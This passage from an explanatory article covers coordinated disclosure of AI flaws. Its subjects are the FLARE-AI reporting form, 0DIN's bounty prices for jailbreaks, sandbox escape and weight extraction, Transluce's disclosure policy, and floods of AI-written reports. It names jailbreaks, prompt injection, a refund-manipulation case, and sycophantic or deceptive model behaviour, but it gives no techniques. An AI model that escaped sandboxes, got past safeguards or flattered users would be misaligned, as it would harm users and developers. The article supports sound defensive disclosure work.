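The paper's sample report shows how much still depends on what people enter. It describes an attack that recovered part of the inner workings of OpenAI's models. The system field lists ChatGPT, the programming interface and a testing website as a single product, and the version field contains only the model's name, "GPT-3.5-Turbo". Readers learn only from the free-text description that the attack needs the programming interface. Longpre and colleagues criticise other forms for missing these same details.

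The sample also has a field for the story of how the tester discovered the flaw. This would be a good place to record failed attempts and the hunch that led to the attack, which most of the records in earlier sections omit. But the sample entry explains why the attack matters instead of how anyone thought of it. A clearer label or a good example might be enough to fix this.

Finally, FLARE-AI suggests recipients. For the kettle refund, it would probably select the model's developer and CERT/CC, along with the AI Incident Database if the shop had lost money. The tester can change the list, or download the file and send it themselves.

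The shop might not be on the list, although only the shop can require approval for late refunds. FLARE-AI covers general-purpose AI systems, and Longpre and Appel acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of the products other companies have built on them. The suggestions also depend on which systems the tester names. If the tester names only one model, the report will not automatically reach the developers of the other two, and someone still has to discover that the flaw transfers to their models.

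Experts at CERT/CC plan to review reports from FLARE-AI, check whether other products are affected and, if necessary, coordinate disclosure among the companies. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notices. The plan depends on CERT/CC having enough staff to test many products, and on AI flaws fitting a system built for software.

### What works so far

FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a public demonstration. Anyone could complete the form, download a report and see a list of suggested recipients, but FLARE-AI delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Zhu and colleagues said they were working with developers, coordinators and databases to extend delivery to the others. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have announced that full delivery is working.

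Nobody had measured FLARE-AI's effects when the paper appeared. In the consultation, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. These sessions revealed confusing terms and missing options, but could not show whether the system leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research.

It would be hard to compare FLARE-AI fairly with a company's usual form because careful testers may be more likely to choose a detailed form. A study could address this by assigning testers to one of the two forms at random, then recording how often the company could reproduce the flaw and how long this took. The most important result would be whether a second developer fixed a flaw it would not otherwise have heard about.

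### Mozilla's bounty for jailbreaks

FLARE-AI does not pay anyone, but 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, buys reports of flaws in many companies' AI systems and coordinates with the developers. 0DIN's *Program Scope* sets prices by the type of flaw: $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards, $2,500 for escaping from the protected area where a model runs code, and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

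0DIN also publishes a taxonomy of jailbreaks and a method for scoring their severity that it describes as reproducible. A score that different people can reproduce would help developers compare reports, since experts can disagree about severity, as they did with EchoLeak.

Under 0DIN's 2025 rules, people who submit the same flaw share the bounty. Ten reports of the same jailbreak therefore cost no more in bounties than one, though someone still has to read all ten. Sharing the bounty also gives later finders a reason to report, and their reports are evidence that other people can discover the attack.

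0DIN's rules require a flaw to be original, unpublished and effective against the latest generation of models. This keeps 0DIN from paying for known flaws, but it gives people little reason to report a well-known jailbreak that has started working again, so developers need their own regression tests to catch those.

Researchers must keep a submission to 0DIN confidential for two weeks while 0DIN checks it and, if 0DIN buys it, until the agreed publication date. A researcher who wants the money may therefore be unable to use FLARE-AI to report the same flaw to everyone affected. Other developers would then have to rely on 0DIN to warn them.

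### Transluce's two sets of rules

Professional evaluators also have to decide whom to tell. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws.

Transluce's policy defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could soon use to cause real harm, and that has a specific, feasible fix. Transluce generally tells the developer first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a genuine effort. If the flaw seems transferable, Transluce may also tell other developers.

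Behavioural flaws include sycophancy, deception and harmful responses to people with mental health problems. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer in advance. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely keep customers from choosing a safer product.

This distinction makes sense. Secrecy would have done little for people using the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, since no attacker was involved and users who knew about the problem could have been more sceptical. But publishing the kettle refund failure would tell swindlers how to take money before the shop had added an approval step.

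Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a vulnerability requires a specific fix, and many jailbreaks have no complete fix. After 60 days, a developer may have made the attack less likely to work without stopping it. Transluce can then withhold dangerous details, so in practice the decision depends more on that exception than on the definition.

Transluce may also withhold some of its attacks so that it can check whether the developer has fixed the general problem or only blocked the examples it received. The withheld attacks serve as a held-out test set, like the ones in Gray Swan's contests. Withholding attacks would be hard if a full FLARE-AI report had already gone to a dozen organisations.

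### One report, many copies

A central collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. FLARE-AI therefore does not store reports centrally. Testers can create a report without revealing their identity or leaving a copy on the server.

But sending a report to more recipients raises the chance that someone leaks it before the flaw is fixed. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the risk is 1% with one recipient and about 11% with twelve. The designers plan to give incident databases only public information and send full technical details to developers, which should help. Testers could reduce the risk further by sending a dangerous attack only to organisations that can fix the flaw or coordinate a fix.

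Some security experts think secrecy now matters less. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who formerly led security for the programming language Go, argues that attackers can use AI to find the same software vulnerabilities as everyone else, so they do not need to wait for a public report. His argument is more convincing for software, where maintainers can often release a fix quickly, than for a jailbreak that remains partly effective for months. It is also weaker for attacks that took a skilled person many hours to find.

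Avoiding a central store also makes duplicate reports harder to find. Security researchers warned the designers that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested using software to detect reports with similar meanings, which requires earlier reports for comparison. If FLARE-AI keeps none, each recipient has to find the duplicates separately, and nobody can easily see that ten testers have reported the same weakness to different companies. Keeping only a short, non-sensitive summary of each report might be a reasonable compromise.

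### Why competitors keep findings to themselves

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could have the same weakness. A company that warns a rival gives away the results of its testing or bounty payments, and may reveal a weakness in its own product. The public benefits from the warning, but the company gets little in return unless the rival does the same.

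The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives developers of advanced models a private way to exchange such information. Companies may be more willing to share privately, since customers and journalists do not see the reports. But outside testers cannot easily learn whether anyone has passed on their findings, and smaller developers and companies such as the online shop may not hear about the findings.

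FLARE-AI avoids this problem by letting the tester send the report to every company directly. It cannot make a company read the report or fix the flaw. It may also favour large companies, which can afford to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, over small ones that receive the same file by email and have nobody to process it.

### When reports become too easy to write

When reports are easy to send, recipients can get more than they can handle. This happened in 2026 to many bounty programmes for ordinary software, and a large share of the reports were written with AI. The reports concerned software bugs rather than flaws in AI models, but people who receive either kind have to sort the useful reports from the useless ones.

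Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes early AI-written reports that cited functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. Stenberg ended curl's bounty on 1 February. The reports then improved in quality but kept arriving in large numbers. Many were duplicates, because several people had run the same tools, and others described real bugs that were not security problems. Each one could take hours or days to assess.

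Stenberg's experience suggests that removing rewards will not prevent a flood of reports, so FLARE-AI could be flooded even though it doesn't pay for them. Better AI does not solve the problem either, because plausible reports take longer to reject than absurd ones.

Other programmes demanded more evidence. In March, Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced that Firefox would pay only for reports with a simple, reproducible test case. GitHub, which hosts software projects, began requiring a working demonstration of the harm an attacker could do. It welcomed the use of AI as long as a person had checked the result.

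In July, GitHub (2026) created an invitation-only programme for researchers with a good record, which pays three to four times as much as the public programme for most findings. Newcomers to the public programme get up to four initial submissions to prove themselves.

Google took the most drastic step when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme from 1 October. It cited a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google had already complained in March about invented bugs and trivial issues, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026).

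The pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. Poireault (2026) explains in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google still accepts reports about the supply chain of its open-source software and has a separate programme for flaws in its AI products. The pause is therefore not evidence that reports of AI flaws have already become unmanageable.

Invalid reports could be harder to manage for AI flaws than for software bugs. An engineer can often confirm a software bug by running one test, whereas an AI flaw may need dozens of attempts and a judgement about what the system should have done. Sending reports to many organisations also multiplies the work. If one careless tester sends an invalid report to ten recipients and each spends half an hour on it, they lose five hours in total. Making the form longer would not deter an AI agent, which can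 fill in 30 fields as easily as six.

GitHub's limits on newcomers would be difficult for FLARE-AI to copy because they depend on knowing who has submitted what, while FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports and keeps no central record of them. Anonymity protects testers who fear retaliation, but it removes the easiest way to recognise people whose reports are usually right.

Strict rules can also exclude real AI flaws. GitHub generally treats prompt injection as the user's responsibility when the user chose to give the malicious text to an AI tool. A developer of AI assistants might reasonably disagree, because assistants are meant to read untrusted text. So one recipient could treat a FLARE-AI report as urgent while another considers the same report out of scope.

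FLARE-AI could require more evidence for reports sent to more recipients. A tester with a single worrying transcript could send it to one developer or to CERT/CC without any statistics. To send it to everyone, the tester would have to include the full conversation, the number of attempts and the result of a harmless comparison, such as asking for the kettle refund without the story. Recipients could automatically reproduce much of this evidence before a person reviewed it. CERT/CC could still send out an unproven report if the possible harm was too serious to wait for more evidence.
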